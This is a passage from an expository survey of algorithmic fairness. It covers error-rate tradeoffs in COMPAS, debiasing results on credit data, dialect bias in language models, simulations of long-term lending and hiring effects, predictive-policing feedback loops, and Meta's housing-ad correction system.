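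Alexandra Chouldechova derived this relation while studying scores that predict reoffending. Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan proved a related result in the same period. They showed that a calibrated score can't have both the same average for borrowers who repay in each group and the same average for defaulters in each group, unless the groups default at the same rate or prediction is perfect.

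These results explain much of the argument over COMPAS, a risk-scoring program used in US courts. *Algorithmic Fairness and Structural Injustice* (Kasirzadeh, 2022) describes ProPublica's objection to both of the program's error rates. COMPAS wrongly rated Black defendants high-risk more often than white defendants, and it rated white defendants who did reoffend low-risk more than one and a half times as often as Black defendants who did. The program's defenders replied that Black and white defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate. Both sides could be right because the two groups' recorded reoffending rates differed.

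Some of the difference in recorded base rates may come from distortions in police data, and better records would remove only that part of the conflict. Ben Green proposes avoiding the conflict by changing the decision that the score informs, which is a structural remedy.

### What corrections achieve on credit records and benchmarks

Correcting a model can reduce its accuracy much less in a realistic setting than in the 60/40 example, because real models already make many errors. *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) studied 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe, where 15.2 per cent of borrowers defaulted within a year. It measured fairness mainly by dividing the disadvantaged group's selection rate by the other group's, so a ratio of 1 means equal rates. It measured accuracy by AUC, the chance that a model ranks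 a random borrower who did not default above a random defaulter, which is 0.5 for guessing.

A simple statistical model had an AUC of 0.734 and a selection-rate ratio of 0.67, even though it used no sensitive traits. A neural network had a higher AUC, 0.792, but a lower ratio, 0.58. Reweighting raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points, so the model correctly ranked about 11 fewer pairs in every 1,000. Adversarial debiasing raised the ratio to 0.84 with an AUC of 0.765, still above the simple model's.

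These gains are useful. If the better-off group's approval rate stayed at 60 per cent, raising the ratio from 0.67 to 0.85 would lift the other group's rate from about 40 to 51 per cent. But the ratio could instead rise because the lender approved fewer people in the better-off group. The results also come from one lender, and the selective labels problem makes them weaker evidence about applicants it would previously have refused, the people a correction is most likely to affect.

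In a larger benchmark, *Software Fairness Dilemma*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) ran eight correction methods on 44 prediction tasks, using five public datasets and four types of model, and repeated each test 20 times. In the 32 tasks with a single sensitive trait, the disadvantaged group's selection rate rose significantly in 64 per cent of tests and fell in 3 per cent. The advantaged group's rate fell in 52 per cent and rose in 7 per cent.

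The table gives the average results for one method of each kind. "Qualified" people are those who really had the favourable outcome, such as good credit.

| Method | Selected, advantaged group | Selected, disadvantaged group | Selected among the qualified, advantaged group | Selected among the qualified, disadvantaged group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 48.9% | 34.8% | 70.4% | 60.5% |
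| Reweighting (data) | 44.6% | 38.5% | 64.6% | 66.1% |
| Adversarial debiasing (training) | 46.2% | 35.4% | 65.4% | 64.9% |
| Equalized odds adjustment (outputs) | 46.5% | 39.2% | 66.0% | 63.1% |

The methods help the disadvantaged group as well as taking favourable predictions away from the advantaged one, unlike some corrections of image and language models in earlier research. But they differ in how much each group gains or loses. Adversarial debiasing lowered the advantaged group's selection rate by 2.7 percentage points and raised the disadvantaged group's by only 0.6, although it did identify more of the qualified people in the disadvantaged group.

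Chen, Li and colleagues describe the pattern as zero-sum and worry that it will make corrections unpopular, so they tried applying the best method only to the disadvantaged group. That group still gained, the other lost nothing, and the overall selection rate was only about 1 percentage point higher than when they applied the method to everyone. A lender could perhaps make the extra loans, but a hospital programme with a fixed number of places could not take extra patients. Using a different procedure for each group also raises the same legal problem as group cut-offs.

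The favourable predictions in the benchmark also don't always benefit the people who receive them. The disadvantaged group's false positive rate rose in 61 per cent of tests, which Chen, Li and colleagues treat as a possible benefit because those people receive a favourable result. But one of the datasets records whether people earn more than $50,000 a year, and predicting that someone does gives that person nothing. In lending, some of the people wrongly predicted to repay would take on debt they can't repay.

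Equal rates can also hide unequal treatment. Ferrara (2026), in *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness*, points out that a model can favour a group on one feature and penalise it on another, so the effects cancel out on average. The lender's model might treat poorer applicants leniently on rent and harshly on gaps in employment. Approval rates would match, but a poorer applicant with an employment gap would still have grounds for complaint.

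To detect this, Ferrara breaks each decision down into the contributions of individual features and trains a second model to predict the applicant's group from those contributions. If the second model does better than chance, the original model treats the groups differently. Ferrara also warns against fixed thresholds such as the four-fifths rule, which can flag random noise in small groups and miss real gaps in large ones.

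### Prejudice that training leaves in place

Language models are harder to correct because they have no single cut-off to move, and the texts they assess often reveal a writer's background without stating it. Developers often correct them through training with human feedback. People rate a model's answers, and further training makes the kinds of answer they prefer more likely.

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) found in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* that corrective training had reduced only the bias that was easy to see. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, tweets in African American English and in standard American English, and measured which adjectives the models associated with the writers. Some of the tweets were translations of each other, differing only in dialect. These tests never mentioned race, but the researchers also asked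 the models explicitly about African Americans in separate tests.

The 2024 study then compared GPT-3 with its successor GPT-3.5, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. On a scale from −2 to 2, the average favourability of the adjectives associated with African Americans rose from 0.22 to 1.05. For speakers of African American English, it went from −1.15 to −1.03, a change small enough to be due to chance. In invented trials where the only evidence was a defendant's statement, the study's models selected conviction in 68.7 per cent of cases when the statement was in African American English and 62.1 per cent when it was in standard English.

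Hofmann and colleagues suggested that commonly used human feedback datasets contain no examples that would train a model to treat the dialects equally. *Dialect vs Demographics* (2026) cites research suggesting two further causes. African American English makes up 0.007 to 0.18 per cent of documents in major training datasets. Reward models, which stand in for human raters during training, also tend to give it lower scores.

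The pattern persists in later models. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (Törnberg, 2026) tested 19 models between January and March 2026, including GPT-5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash. The models read short introductions and answered yes-or-no questions about each person, such as whether the person was hireable. In one experiment, the introductions differed only in the person's first name, and in another they had the same content but differed in dialect.

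All 19 models rated people as hireable more often with Black names than with white ones, by 3.1 percentage points on average, though the difference was not statistically significant in any one model. All 19 did so less often with African American English than with standard English, by 30.5 points on average, and the difference was significant in 14. Törnberg thinks developers may have overcorrected for names because auditors can easily check them. This is plausible, but the study did not compare models before and after training.

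The dialect experiment used only 15 pairs of introductions, and Törnberg wrote the dialect versions by applying a list of grammatical features. The largest gap, 77 points, was in whether the text had a professional tone. One could defend that gap as an accurate reflection of what employers regard as professional. The same defence is much less convincing for prison, which Llama 4 Maverick associated with 22 per cent of the introductions in African American English and none of those in standard English.

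The way a user presents the texts also affects the bias. Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026), in *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, had three older models rate 2,019 pairs of tweets on 12 traits, such as intelligence and rudeness. The models generally favoured standard English, and did so more strongly when given both versions together. For DeepSeek-V3, the standardised difference grew by 52 per cent on average. An employer ranking applicants would make this kind of comparison. The models in Törnberg's study also received the two dialects mixed in batches of ten, which may have enlarged the gaps.

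Kondapally and colleagues found that naming the dialect often made the bias worse, and they present this as contrary to what Hofmann and colleagues found in 2024. But the two experiments tested different things. Hofmann and colleagues named African Americans without giving a sample of their speech, while Kondapally and colleagues added a label to a tweet already in the dialect. A model could easily pass the first test and fail the second.

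They also tried to correct one model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, directly by training it to give the African American English version of a tweet the score it had given the standard version. When the model rated tweets one at a time, the setting most like its training data, the average difference between the two versions shrank for half of the traits. When it compared tweets side by side, the difference shrank for four traits and grew for eight.

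Some of the measured effects are small. *From a River in Gilead to the Inference Distributions* (Abdullah and Orji, 2026) examined how strongly ten open-weight models associated four varieties of English with adjectives relevant to housing. The models linked African American English and Nigerian Pidgin to negative adjectives more strongly than they did standard American English. But the average differences were less than a fifth of a standard deviation, and only modestly larger than those from swapping trivial details, such as whether a person likes red or blue. For Nigerian Pidgin, opposites such as "loud" and "quiet" both became more likely, which doesn't look like a coherent stereotype.

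The direction of the bias against African American English is much more consistent across these studies than its size, and none of them measured real decisions by landlords or employers. They are still good evidence that a developer can correct a model's response to one sign of race and leave its response to another unchanged. An audit that varied only applicants' names would have found no hiring bias in Törnberg's 19 models.

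### What the measures leave out

A developer can add a dialect test to an audit, but Kasirzadeh argues that more tests of this kind would not fix a deeper limitation of fairness measures. Most of these measures describe how an algorithm distributes something, such as loans, scores or errors, at the moment of decision. They leave out who has power over whom and how people came to need the decision.

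Kasirzadeh's example is Mandy, a low-paid single mother in a city where a large technology company has driven up housing costs. Her landlord evicts her to renovate and raise the rent. She can't afford anywhere else, so she applies for a loan from a bank that uses the company's algorithm. The company has made the algorithm satisfy equal opportunity, the measure that compares approval rates among good borrowers. Mandy gets the maximum loan, and the company announces that it has put social justice into practice.

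The model scores well on the fairness measure, but Mandy is no better off. The landlord can still evict her, the company still shapes the housing market, and she will probably fall into debt. Equal approval rates don't capture these circumstances, because they would be the same if Mandy had a secure tenancy and wanted the loan for a car. Kasirzadeh concludes that a fair distribution of loans has little social significance while the source of the injustice remains, and that its moral force depends on a wider assessment of the injustices around it.

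The example combines two problems. If Mandy is unlikely to repay, equal opportunity does not require the bank to lend to her, because it protects only borrowers who would repay. The bank has made a bad loan, perhaps because its model predicts repayment poorly or leaves out the burden repayment would place on her. Better predictions or a different target variable could address that problem, but not the landlord's power to evict her or the company's influence over the city. Kasirzadeh's argument is much stronger on those last two points.

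The argument also doesn't show that partial measures are useless. Suppose the bank's model wrongly rejected tenants who would have repaid. Measuring its error rates would reveal this, though it would reveal nothing about landlords, and correcting the model would help those tenants even if rents stayed high. In the health-care study, the manufacturer likewise learned what to change from the comparison of illness, even though that comparison didn't explain why Black patients received less care.

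Kasirzadeh accepts part of this reply, saying that research should take local questions of distribution seriously and describing structural and distributive justice as "complements to each other, not competitors". The disagreement is over how much a local improvement is worth on its own.

The loan may greatly help a tenant who can afford it, but it could be worse for Mandy than a refusal. Both loans count equally as successes in an approval rate, so telling them apart requires data on how borrowers fare in the years after they receive the money.

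## What happens when decisions are repeated over years

When a lender approves more people from a poorer group, the loans change those people's finances. Those who repay can borrow more cheaply next time, while those who default may struggle to borrow at all. By the time the same people apply again, the gap between the groups could have narrowed or widened. The argument for using technical remedies to reduce discrimination while slower reform proceeds holds only if those remedies don't widen the gap.

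Researchers have studied the effects of repeated decisions mostly through mathematical models and simulations. Some start from real credit scores or police records, but they still have to assume how a loan, a job or a patrol changes what happens next.

### Which extra loans help a group

Liu, Dean and colleagues (2018), in *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning*, modelled a single round of lending. The lender approves everyone whose credit score clears a cut-off. A borrower's score rises after a repaid loan and falls after a default, and an applicant whom the lender refuses keeps the same score. In their simulations, a repaid loan adds 75 points and a default takes away 150, on a scale from 300 to 850. For a borrower whose chance of repaying is p:

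expected change in score = 75p − 150(1 − p)

This is positive only when p is above two-thirds. The lender has a higher break-even point, because a default costs it the money it lent while a repaid loan earns only interest. If a default costs four times what a repaid loan earns, the expected profit is proportional to p − 4(1 − p), which is positive only when p is above 0.8.

Borrowers between those two thresholds lose money for the lender but gain credit-score points on average, so a fairness rule that makes the lender approve them helps their group. Extra loans to borrowers with less than a two-thirds chance of repaying do more harm than good on average.

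Suppose that of 1,000 applicants, 200 have a 90 per cent chance of repaying, 300 have a 75 per cent chance and 500 have a 50 per cent chance. The table shows profit as a multiple of what the lender earns on one repaid loan.

| Whom the lender approves | Share approved | Average change in the group's score | Lender's profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the 90 per cent borrowers | 20% | +10.5 | 100 |
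| Also the 75 per cent borrowers | 50% | +16.1 | 25 |
| Also 300 of the 50 per cent borrowers | 80% | +4.9 | −425 |
| Everyone | 100% | −2.6 | −725 |

A lender that cares only about profit would choose the first row. A moderate fairness rule would move it to the second, where the group does best. Requiring it to approve 80 per cent would leave the group with a smaller gain than having no rule, which Liu and colleagues call relative harm. Approving everyone would lower the group's average score, which they call active harm.

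Even the best rule in the table may not close the gap between the groups' average scores. Suppose a wealthier group has 1,000 applicants, and the lender approves only the 600 who each have a 90 per cent chance of repaying. That group's average score rises by 31.5 points. Without a fairness rule for the poorer group, the gap grows by 21 points in one round. The best rule helps people who would otherwise miss out, but the gap still grows by about 15 points.

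Small minorities are more exposed to overlending when a lender must approve both groups at the same rate but can choose that rate. If the poorer group is small, the lender loses less in total from bad loans to its members than it would from refusing good borrowers in the majority. The lender therefore keeps the majority's approval rate high and raises the minority's rate to match.

Equal opportunity, which equalises approval rates among good borrowers only, is often more cautious, but it can be too cautious. A lender may approve a smaller share of the poorer group than of the richer group overall, yet a larger share of the poorer group's good borrowers. Equal opportunity would then lead the lender to make fewer loans to the poorer group. Liu and colleagues found cases in which each rule helped while the other did harm, and concluded that neither is better in all settings.

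They then ran the model on 301,536 American credit scores from 2003, with a population of borrowers that was 18 per cent Black and 82 per cent white. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. Equal opportunity raised it by about as much as profit-seeking did. When a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, the lender was so strict that none of the rules lowered the average.

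The scores and repayment rates in that simulation are real, but the researchers chose the 75 and 150 points and the lender's losses. They also assumed that a refusal does the applicant no harm, but someone a bank turns down might borrow from a more expensive lender or lose the chance to buy a home. If a refusal were, on average, as harmful as losing 15 points, a loan would be better than a refusal for anyone whose chance of repaying was above 60 per cent, instead of 67.

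The lender's caution also protects borrowers in this model. Liu and colleagues proved that a profit-seeking lender can't lower a group's average score, but only if the lender's break-even point is higher than the borrower's. A lender that earns money from late fees or sells its loans to investors may have a lower break-even point. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* connects the 2008 financial crisis to well-meant policies that lowered barriers to homeownership but exposed many low-income Black women to predatory loans.

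Errors in the data make fairness rules more useful. If a lender underestimates how many people in the poorer group will repay, it refuses some who would gain from a loan, and a rule that raises the group's approval rate can get them approved. Liu and colleagues also suggest a more direct approach: the lender limits how much profit it will give up, then maximises the group's average score within that limit. With a limit of 75 units, the lender in the example would choose the option in the second row. The lender must know fairly accurately how loans affect borrowers, which is harder to predict than who will repay.

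A lender may eventually recover some of what a fairness rule costs it. In *The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness*, Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026) adapted the same model to study how a lender fares when its applicants return. A loan to someone at the lender's break-even point earns nothing on average. But if the borrower repays, the next loan is likely to be profitable, and if the borrower defaults, the lender can refuse the next application. They proved that when a lender with returning applicants gives fairness little or no weight, giving it more could improve either cost or fairness without worsening the other.

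The proof covers rules that never lower any group's approval rate. If a rule can also reduce lending to the wealthier group, the lender's gain on one group has to exceed its loss on the other. Valdrighi and colleagues also warn that if a lender measures its performance by accuracy, its results can improve while borrowers suffer, because borrowers whose finances collapse become easier to classify.

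### Changing what a default costs

The two-thirds threshold depends on the penalty for a default, and someone other than the model's developer may be able to reduce that penalty. *Structural Interventions and the Dynamics of Inequality* builds a mortgage model around this possibility. A borrower's chance of repaying in future rises by k after a payment on time and falls by c × k after a late one, so c measures how large the penalty is compared with the reward. The borrower gains on average when:

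p > c ÷ (1 + c)

The threshold is two-thirds when c = 2, as in the 75 and 150 points above, and falls to one-half when c = 1. A borrower with a 60 per cent chance of repaying would then gain 15 points on average instead of losing 15, even though the scoring model hasn't changed.

In the mortgage model, the lender must use the same cut-off for everyone, to reflect American law. If the share of people above every possible score is at least as large in the wealthier group as in the poorer one, no cut-off can both help the poorer group and narrow the gap. Both groups do best when the cut-off is the borrowers' break-even point, but the wealthier group gains at least as much there, because more of its members get loans and those who do are generally more likely to repay. The lender can narrow the gap only by levelling down, which means choosing a cut-off that is worse for both groups.

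Over many rounds, each group in the model splits in two. Some members become certain to repay, and the rest fall below the cut-off and stay there for good, because the model makes the severe assumption that nothing outside the lending process ever helps them. According to the same paper, Williams and Kolter used a slightly different rule for how borrowers change and found that fairness rules sometimes bring groups together while unconstrained lending drives them apart.

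The researchers compared changing the cut-off, lowering the penalty for everyone, and lowering it only for the disadvantaged group. They used data on 2021 mortgage applications in Massachusetts, used a separate set of loans to estimate each applicant's risk of paying late, and simulated 20 rounds. When the penalty was smaller than the reward, nearly everyone eventually became a reliable payer and the choice of policy hardly mattered. When the penalty was larger and the policymaker could reduce it substantially, reducing it for everyone worked best. When the policymaker could reduce it only slightly and cared mostly about equality, changing the cut-off worked best, because the method counts a loss to the wealthier group as progress towards equality.

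This argument for looking beyond the model is useful, but the mortgage data are only a starting point. The risk estimate used four facts about each loan, and the simulation reconsidered every applicant in every round, which real lenders don't do. A smaller penalty for a late payment also has to reduce the actual harm to the borrower. If a credit bureau deducts fewer points, the borrower still owes the money, although cheaper credit may make it easier to pay. Letting borrowers postpone payments helps them more directly. The paper cites research finding that such programmes reduced inequalities during the first years of the COVID-19 pandemic and helped families who had lost work keep some savings.

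### How people respond to a hiring standard

Borrowers in these models only react to what happens to them. Workers may also plan ahead, deciding whether to train based on how they expect employers to treat them. Two papers by economists and computer scientists reach different conclusions about the results of this planning when employers must hire equally from two groups.

Hu and Chen (2017), in *A Short-term Intervention for Long-term Fairness in the Labor Market*, describe a rule that eventually makes itself unnecessary. In their model, two groups have the same range of natural ability, but one has a worse reputation, meaning that a smaller share of its members do well in skilled jobs. This worse reputation makes gaining skills more expensive for the group's members, for example because they grow up in segregated neighbourhoods with fewer resources.

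1. Each person decides whether to pay for education by comparing its cost with the extra wage in a skilled job.
2. Employers hire people into temporary jobs and must take the same share of each group. To do so, they ask for less education from the group that has to pay more for it.
3. Workers choose how hard to work, which affects whether their results are good or bad. The results go on their personal record.
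4. Workers later move to a permanent market, where employers hire on personal records alone and no group rule applies.
5. Good results improve the group's reputation, which makes education cheaper for its next generation. More of them qualify, and employers need a smaller difference in entry requirements.

The groups converge because the gap shrinks on each pass through this cycle. Let q be the share of a group's hired workers who are qualified, and g the share who produce good results. For the two groups B and W:

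difference between g for B and W ≤ ε × difference between q for B and W, where ε is less than 1

Qualified workers sometimes fail and unqualified ones sometimes succeed, so the groups' results differ less than their qualifications do. If ε is one-half, a gap of 20 percentage points in qualifications produces a gap of at most 10 points in results. If the next generation's qualifications differ by no more than that, the gap in results falls to at most 5 points, and so on. Eventually, employers would choose equal hiring anyway.

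If employers instead set a single education requirement for everyone, the gap can last indefinitely. Education costs more for members of the group with the worse reputation, so they need more ability to meet the requirement, and employers miss capable people. Hu and Chen proved that their rule makes some people better off and nobody worse off in the long run if employers want more skilled workers than they can find. The members of the other group who lose a temporary job under the rule would not have met the permanent market's standard anyway.

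The result depends on strong assumptions. Every employer must follow the rule, and employers in the permanent market must judge records without prejudice. A group's success must make education cheaper for its younger members, and a difference in reputation must not produce a larger difference in qualifications. The rule may also have to last for generations. If a government removed it early, employers could return to a single requirement while the groups' reputations still differed, and the gap might persist.

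This rule is also hard to classify as either a technical or a structural remedy. It changes whom employers select, as an adjustment to a hiring model would. But one company adjusting its own software would have little effect on a whole group's reputation, so the rule needs an authority that can bind the entire market.

In *Will Affirmative-Action Policies Eliminate Negative Stereotypes?*, Coate and Loury (1993) showed that a similar rule can preserve the beliefs it is meant to remove. In their model, two groups of workers start out identical, and employers assign each worker to an ordinary job or a better one. Only workers who have paid for training do well in the better job. Employers can't see who has trained, so they rely on the worker's group and an imperfect signal, such as a test.

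Employers can make a false belief about a group come true by acting on it. If they think that few of its members have trained, they demand a higher test result from that group. Its members then see less point in training, so fewer of them train.

Now suppose a government requires employers to give the better job to the same share of each group. The effect depends on how the new standard changes the value of training:

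value of training = extra pay × (chance of the better job with training − chance without it)

The figures below are hypothetical and assume that the better job pays $20,000 more.

| Standard | Chance with training | Chance without training | Value of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very strict | 30% | 5% | $5,000 |
| Moderate | 80% | 20% | $12,000 |
| Very lenient | 99% | 90% | $1,800 |

A rule that makes employers promote workers from a particular group can lead them to relax their standards for that group. If an employer moves from a very strict standard to a moderate one, training becomes more worthwhile, more people in the group train, and the employer's low opinion of them disappears. If the standard becomes very lenient, people can expect the better job whether or not they train, so few of them do. The employer then continues to think badly of the group and keeps the standard low to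 comply with the rule. Coate and Loury proved that either outcome is possible, and that the rule can leave employers with an even lower opinion of the group than before. They suggest that rewarding workers directly for advancement would be more reliable than making employers promote them.

The two papers differ mainly in what happens after someone gets a job. In the model by Hu and Chen, workers who enter under a lower requirement must still meet a common standard later, and their success lowers the cost of education for others. In the model by Coate and Loury, the decision is final and training costs never change. This suggests that a preference at entry, followed by equal standards for promotion, is less risky than a preference at every stage, although the comparison does not show which model is closer to a real labour market.

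The incentive problem may be weaker when software makes the decision, because workers can respond to a standard only if they have some idea what it is. An applicant who plays pymetrics' games and never learns how the company scores them can hardly decide to train less because the cut-off has moved.

Stereotypes caused by social inequality can survive even when colleges ignore group membership, as Krishnamurthy and Edlin showed in a theoretical model in *Affirmative Action and Stereotypes in Higher Education Admissions*. If a disadvantaged group has fewer applicants far above the admission standard, the members a college admits will still be weaker on average than its other students. To eliminate the stereotype, a college would have to demand more from disadvantaged applicants, which few people would call fair.

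### When decisions produce their own data

A gap can also grow in the records while people's behaviour stays the same. This is a feedback loop, in which a model's decisions change the people or data that later models learn from. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) studies software that sends patrols where it predicts crime and then learns from the crimes those patrols find.

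Suppose officers find a crime on 10 per cent of patrols in neighbourhood A and 11 per cent in neighbourhood B. In the first year, the police make 500 patrols in each and record 50 crimes in A and 55 in B. They then divide each year's patrols in proportion to the crimes they recorded the year before. In the second year, B gets 524 of the 1,000 patrols, and officers record about 58 crimes there and 48 in A. After ten years B gets 72 per cent of the patrols, and after fifty it gets 99 per cent, although the share of patrols that find a crime is still only one percentage point higher there than in A.

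Ensign and colleagues proved a similar result for a model that picks each day's patrol destination at random, with each neighbourhood's probability proportional to the crimes recorded there so far. The neighbourhood with the 11 per cent rate eventually gets every patrol. If the two rates are identical, the long-run division of patrols depends on chance and on the initial records rather than on the rates.

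Their correction is to discard some of the crimes that patrols discover. The more patrols a neighbourhood gets, the more of its records the software ignores. If a and b are the shares of patrols that go to neighbourhoods A and B, the software keeps a record from A with probability b and a record from B with probability a:

records kept from A : records kept from B = (a × crime rate in A × b) : (b × crime rate in B × a)

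The patrol shares are the same on both sides, so they cancel, leaving the ratio of the two crime rates. In the second year of the example, the software would keep about 27 records from one neighbourhood and 25 from the other, again a difference of 10 per cent.

The researchers tested this in simulations based on police records and estimates of drug use in Oakland, California. They paired the neighbourhood that had the most police records with a randomly chosen one. Estimated drug use would have justified sending 61 per cent of patrols to the first neighbourhood, but a simple model that learned only from patrols sent all of them there. With the correction, the model settled near 61 per cent. The researchers also simulated PredPol, a commercial program. Filtering its data in the same way moved its predictions closer to the correct ratio, though the predictions still varied a lot. Adding crimes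 that residents reported reduced the original problem but did not eliminate it.

Here a technical remedy prevents a model from widening a gap, and a developer could apply it without waiting for social reform. But the proof assumes that officers find crime, and residents report it, at the true rate in each neighbourhood. Ensign and colleagues say there is considerable evidence against this assumption and that their correction might not work without it. If officers arrest people in one neighbourhood for conduct they ignore in another, the corrected software will learn the wrong ratio. The correction also assumes that patrols should be proportional to crime, which residents who already feel overpoliced may dispute.

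Lenders face a similar difficulty, known as selective labels, because they see outcomes only for the people they approve. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* (2026) proves that a small fairness gap among those people does not guarantee a small gap in the whole population. It proposes adding a model that predicts the missing outcomes. In partly simulated tests, this worked about as well as a system that could see everybody's true outcome. But the method depends on good predictions for people the lender has refused, about whom it knows least.

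### Newer models and missing field evidence

*Fixed Points and Stochastic Meritocracies* (2025) identifies chance and social networks as two further causes of a gap. Even if every decision is fair and rewards merit at the time, a few lucky early successes can bring later opportunities to the same people and their contacts. Auditing any single decision would not reveal this pattern.

Other results are more encouraging. Jabbari and Wang (2026), in *Price of Fairness in Short-Term and Long-Term Algorithmic Selections*, found that a fairness rule for a single round can cause a large loss even when two groups are almost identical. But in their model, simple policies of investing in people can eliminate the gap over time at a low cost. This supports judging a correction by its long-term effects, as Liu and colleagues proposed, instead of by how equal the results are today.

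These conclusions depend on how the researchers assume people change. *Simulating Eutopia* (2026) criticises earlier work for assuming that a population follows fixed rules whatever policy an institution adopts. A borrower who knows a bank has become more generous may borrow for different reasons, and a rival lender may change its terms. A model that leaves out these responses could be wrong about the direction of the effect as well as its size.

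The evidence on repeated decisions is much weaker than the evidence on what a correction does at the moment of decision. Hu and Chen, like Coate and Loury, prove results about imaginary labour markets. The lending and policing studies use real data on scores, mortgages and crime, but they simulate everything that happens afterwards. None of this work follows actual borrowers, workers or neighbourhoods after an institution corrected its model. The studies are good evidence that a correction can either backfire or start a lasting improvement, but they can't establish how often either happens.

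A lender could measure the most important missing quantity, the effect of a loan on someone it would normally refuse, by following applicants who scored just above and just below its cut-off. These groups are almost alike when they apply, so a difference in their finances three years later would come mostly from the loan. If the approved applicants were better off, the lender would have reason to lower the cut-off slightly, and could then repeat the comparison there. If they were worse off, approving more people like them would widen the gap, even though the lender's approval rates would look fairer.

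## What corrections have done in real use

Correcting a model changes a score or a ranking, but whether anyone is better off depends on what people and institutions do with it, such as whether a judge follows a recommendation or how many students a college can advise. Few institutions have released enough information for outsiders to trace a correction's effects on the people it was meant to help. Two of the best-documented cases are Meta's housing advertisements and Amsterdam's checks on welfare applications.

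### Meta's housing advertisements

In June 2022 the US government sued Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, over the way it delivered housing ads. An advertiser might ask to reach every adult in a city, but Meta's software decides which of them see the ad, partly by predicting who will respond. The government alleged that this software relied in part on traits protected by the Fair Housing Act, according to the Justice Department's case summary, *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*

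The two sides settled within a week. Meta paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the most the Act then allowed, and stopped offering housing advertisers a tool that found people who resembled other users. It also agreed to build a correction called the Variance Reduction System. The settlement provided for court oversight until June 27, 2026.

The system compares the people who see an ad with the eligible audience, meaning the people who match the advertiser's targeting choices. It counts impressions, each of which is one showing of an ad to one person. Timmaraju, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Fairness in Personalized Ads Using Impression Variance Aware Reinforcement Learning*, define variance as the smallest share of impressions that would have to move between groups to make the two audiences match:

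variance = ½ × the sum, over all groups, of |eligible share − delivered share|

Suppose men and women each have an eligible share of 50 per cent, but men receive 40 per cent of the impressions and women 60 per cent. The variance is ½ × (0.1 + 0.1) = 0.1, so moving a tenth of the impressions from women to men would remove it.

Meta calculates the eligible share from all the ads that eligible users saw in the previous 30 days, so people who use its apps more count for more. If a city has equal numbers of eligible men and women, but each woman sees 60 ads and each man 40, Meta will treat 60 per cent as the correct share for women. The formula takes the advertiser's targeting as given, so it can't detect an unfair choice of audience. Meta deals with that through separate rules. Austin (2023) writes in *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* that US housing advertisers may not target people by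 age, gender or ZIP code.

Meta does not record users' race. It estimates the racial make-up of each audience from surnames and ZIP codes, and adds random noise to the totals to protect privacy.

In January 2023 the Justice Department and Meta agreed on what share of housing ads had to stay below certain levels of variance. The consulting firm Guidehouse checks the results every four months. The table gives the figures for ads with more than 1,000 impressions between May and August 2024, from Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification* (2024).

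| Variance allowed | Share of ads required to comply | Share that complied |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, up to 10% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 84.5% | 89.0% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 81.0% | 85.5% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 61.0% | 68.8% |

Meta met every target, but Guidehouse calculated the shares from totals that Meta supplied and received no information about what the correction cost advertisers.

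The correction works through the auction that Meta runs whenever it has space to show someone an ad. Each competing ad gets a total value, and the highest one wins:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated chance of a response + quality score

Advertisers generally set a budget and leave the bidding to Meta. The correction multiplies the bid for some users. Suppose a housing ad has a total value of 12 points, with 10 from the bid and the chance of a response combined and 2 from the ad's quality. It would lose to an ad worth 13. Multiplying the bid by 1.2 would raise the 10 points to 12 and the total to 14, so the housing ad would win.

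The software that picks the adjustment receives a numerical summary of the user and information on which groups have seen too little or too much of the ad so far, but not the user's sex or race. In training, Meta rewarded it for impressions that went to under-served groups and penalised it for impressions that went to over-served ones. It therefore learned which kinds of user tend to bring an ad's audience closer to the eligible audience.

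### What the correction did to the ads

Imana, Shen and colleagues ran the first independent test of the system on live ads, reported in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery* (2025). They bought each ad twice, once with the label "housing", which turns the correction on, and once without it. Meta can reject a real housing ad that lacks the label, so the researchers used ads for other things, including a hair product, golf and university courses. Each copy ran for 24 hours on a budget of $20. The audiences came from lists of 30,000 North Carolina voters, balanced by race and sex. Half of the 36 pairs tested variance by race and half by sex.

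The correction changed who saw the ads. Variance by race was above 10 per cent in all 18 pairs without it, but fell below 10 per cent in all 18 with it, and below 5 per cent in 15 of them. Variance by sex was already below 5 per cent in 15 pairs without the correction, so there was less to correct.

The researchers could not see Meta's eligible shares, so they estimated them from the average audience of the corrected ads. This probably makes those ads look closer to the target than they were. But the change in audience doesn't depend on the estimate. Black users received 60 to 65 per cent of the hair ad's impressions without the correction and 43 to 44 per cent when the ad had the housing label.

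On average, the corrected ads also reached 9.8 per cent fewer people, and the cost of reaching 1,000 people rose by 12 per cent. A landlord with a fixed budget would therefore reach fewer possible tenants. These figures include any other effect the housing label has on delivery. The two copies of each ad also went to separate audiences, where they may have faced different competitors, although the researchers repeated every test on three audiences.

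The settlement also permits levelling down, which means closing a gap by showing an ad less to the group that sees it more. If women and men each make up half of the eligible audience, and an ad gets 600 impressions among women and 400 among men, cutting the women's impressions to 400 would bring the variance to zero without helping any men. In four of the six pairs for the hair product, the ad reached fewer people in both of the groups compared. The correction was meant to reduce discrimination, but it showed this ad less to Black users and women, the groups that had been seeing it more.

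Counting impressions instead of people can hide unequal ad delivery. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, describes an ad that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times. If men and women make up equal shares of the eligible audience, the variance is zero because each group accounts for 100 impressions.

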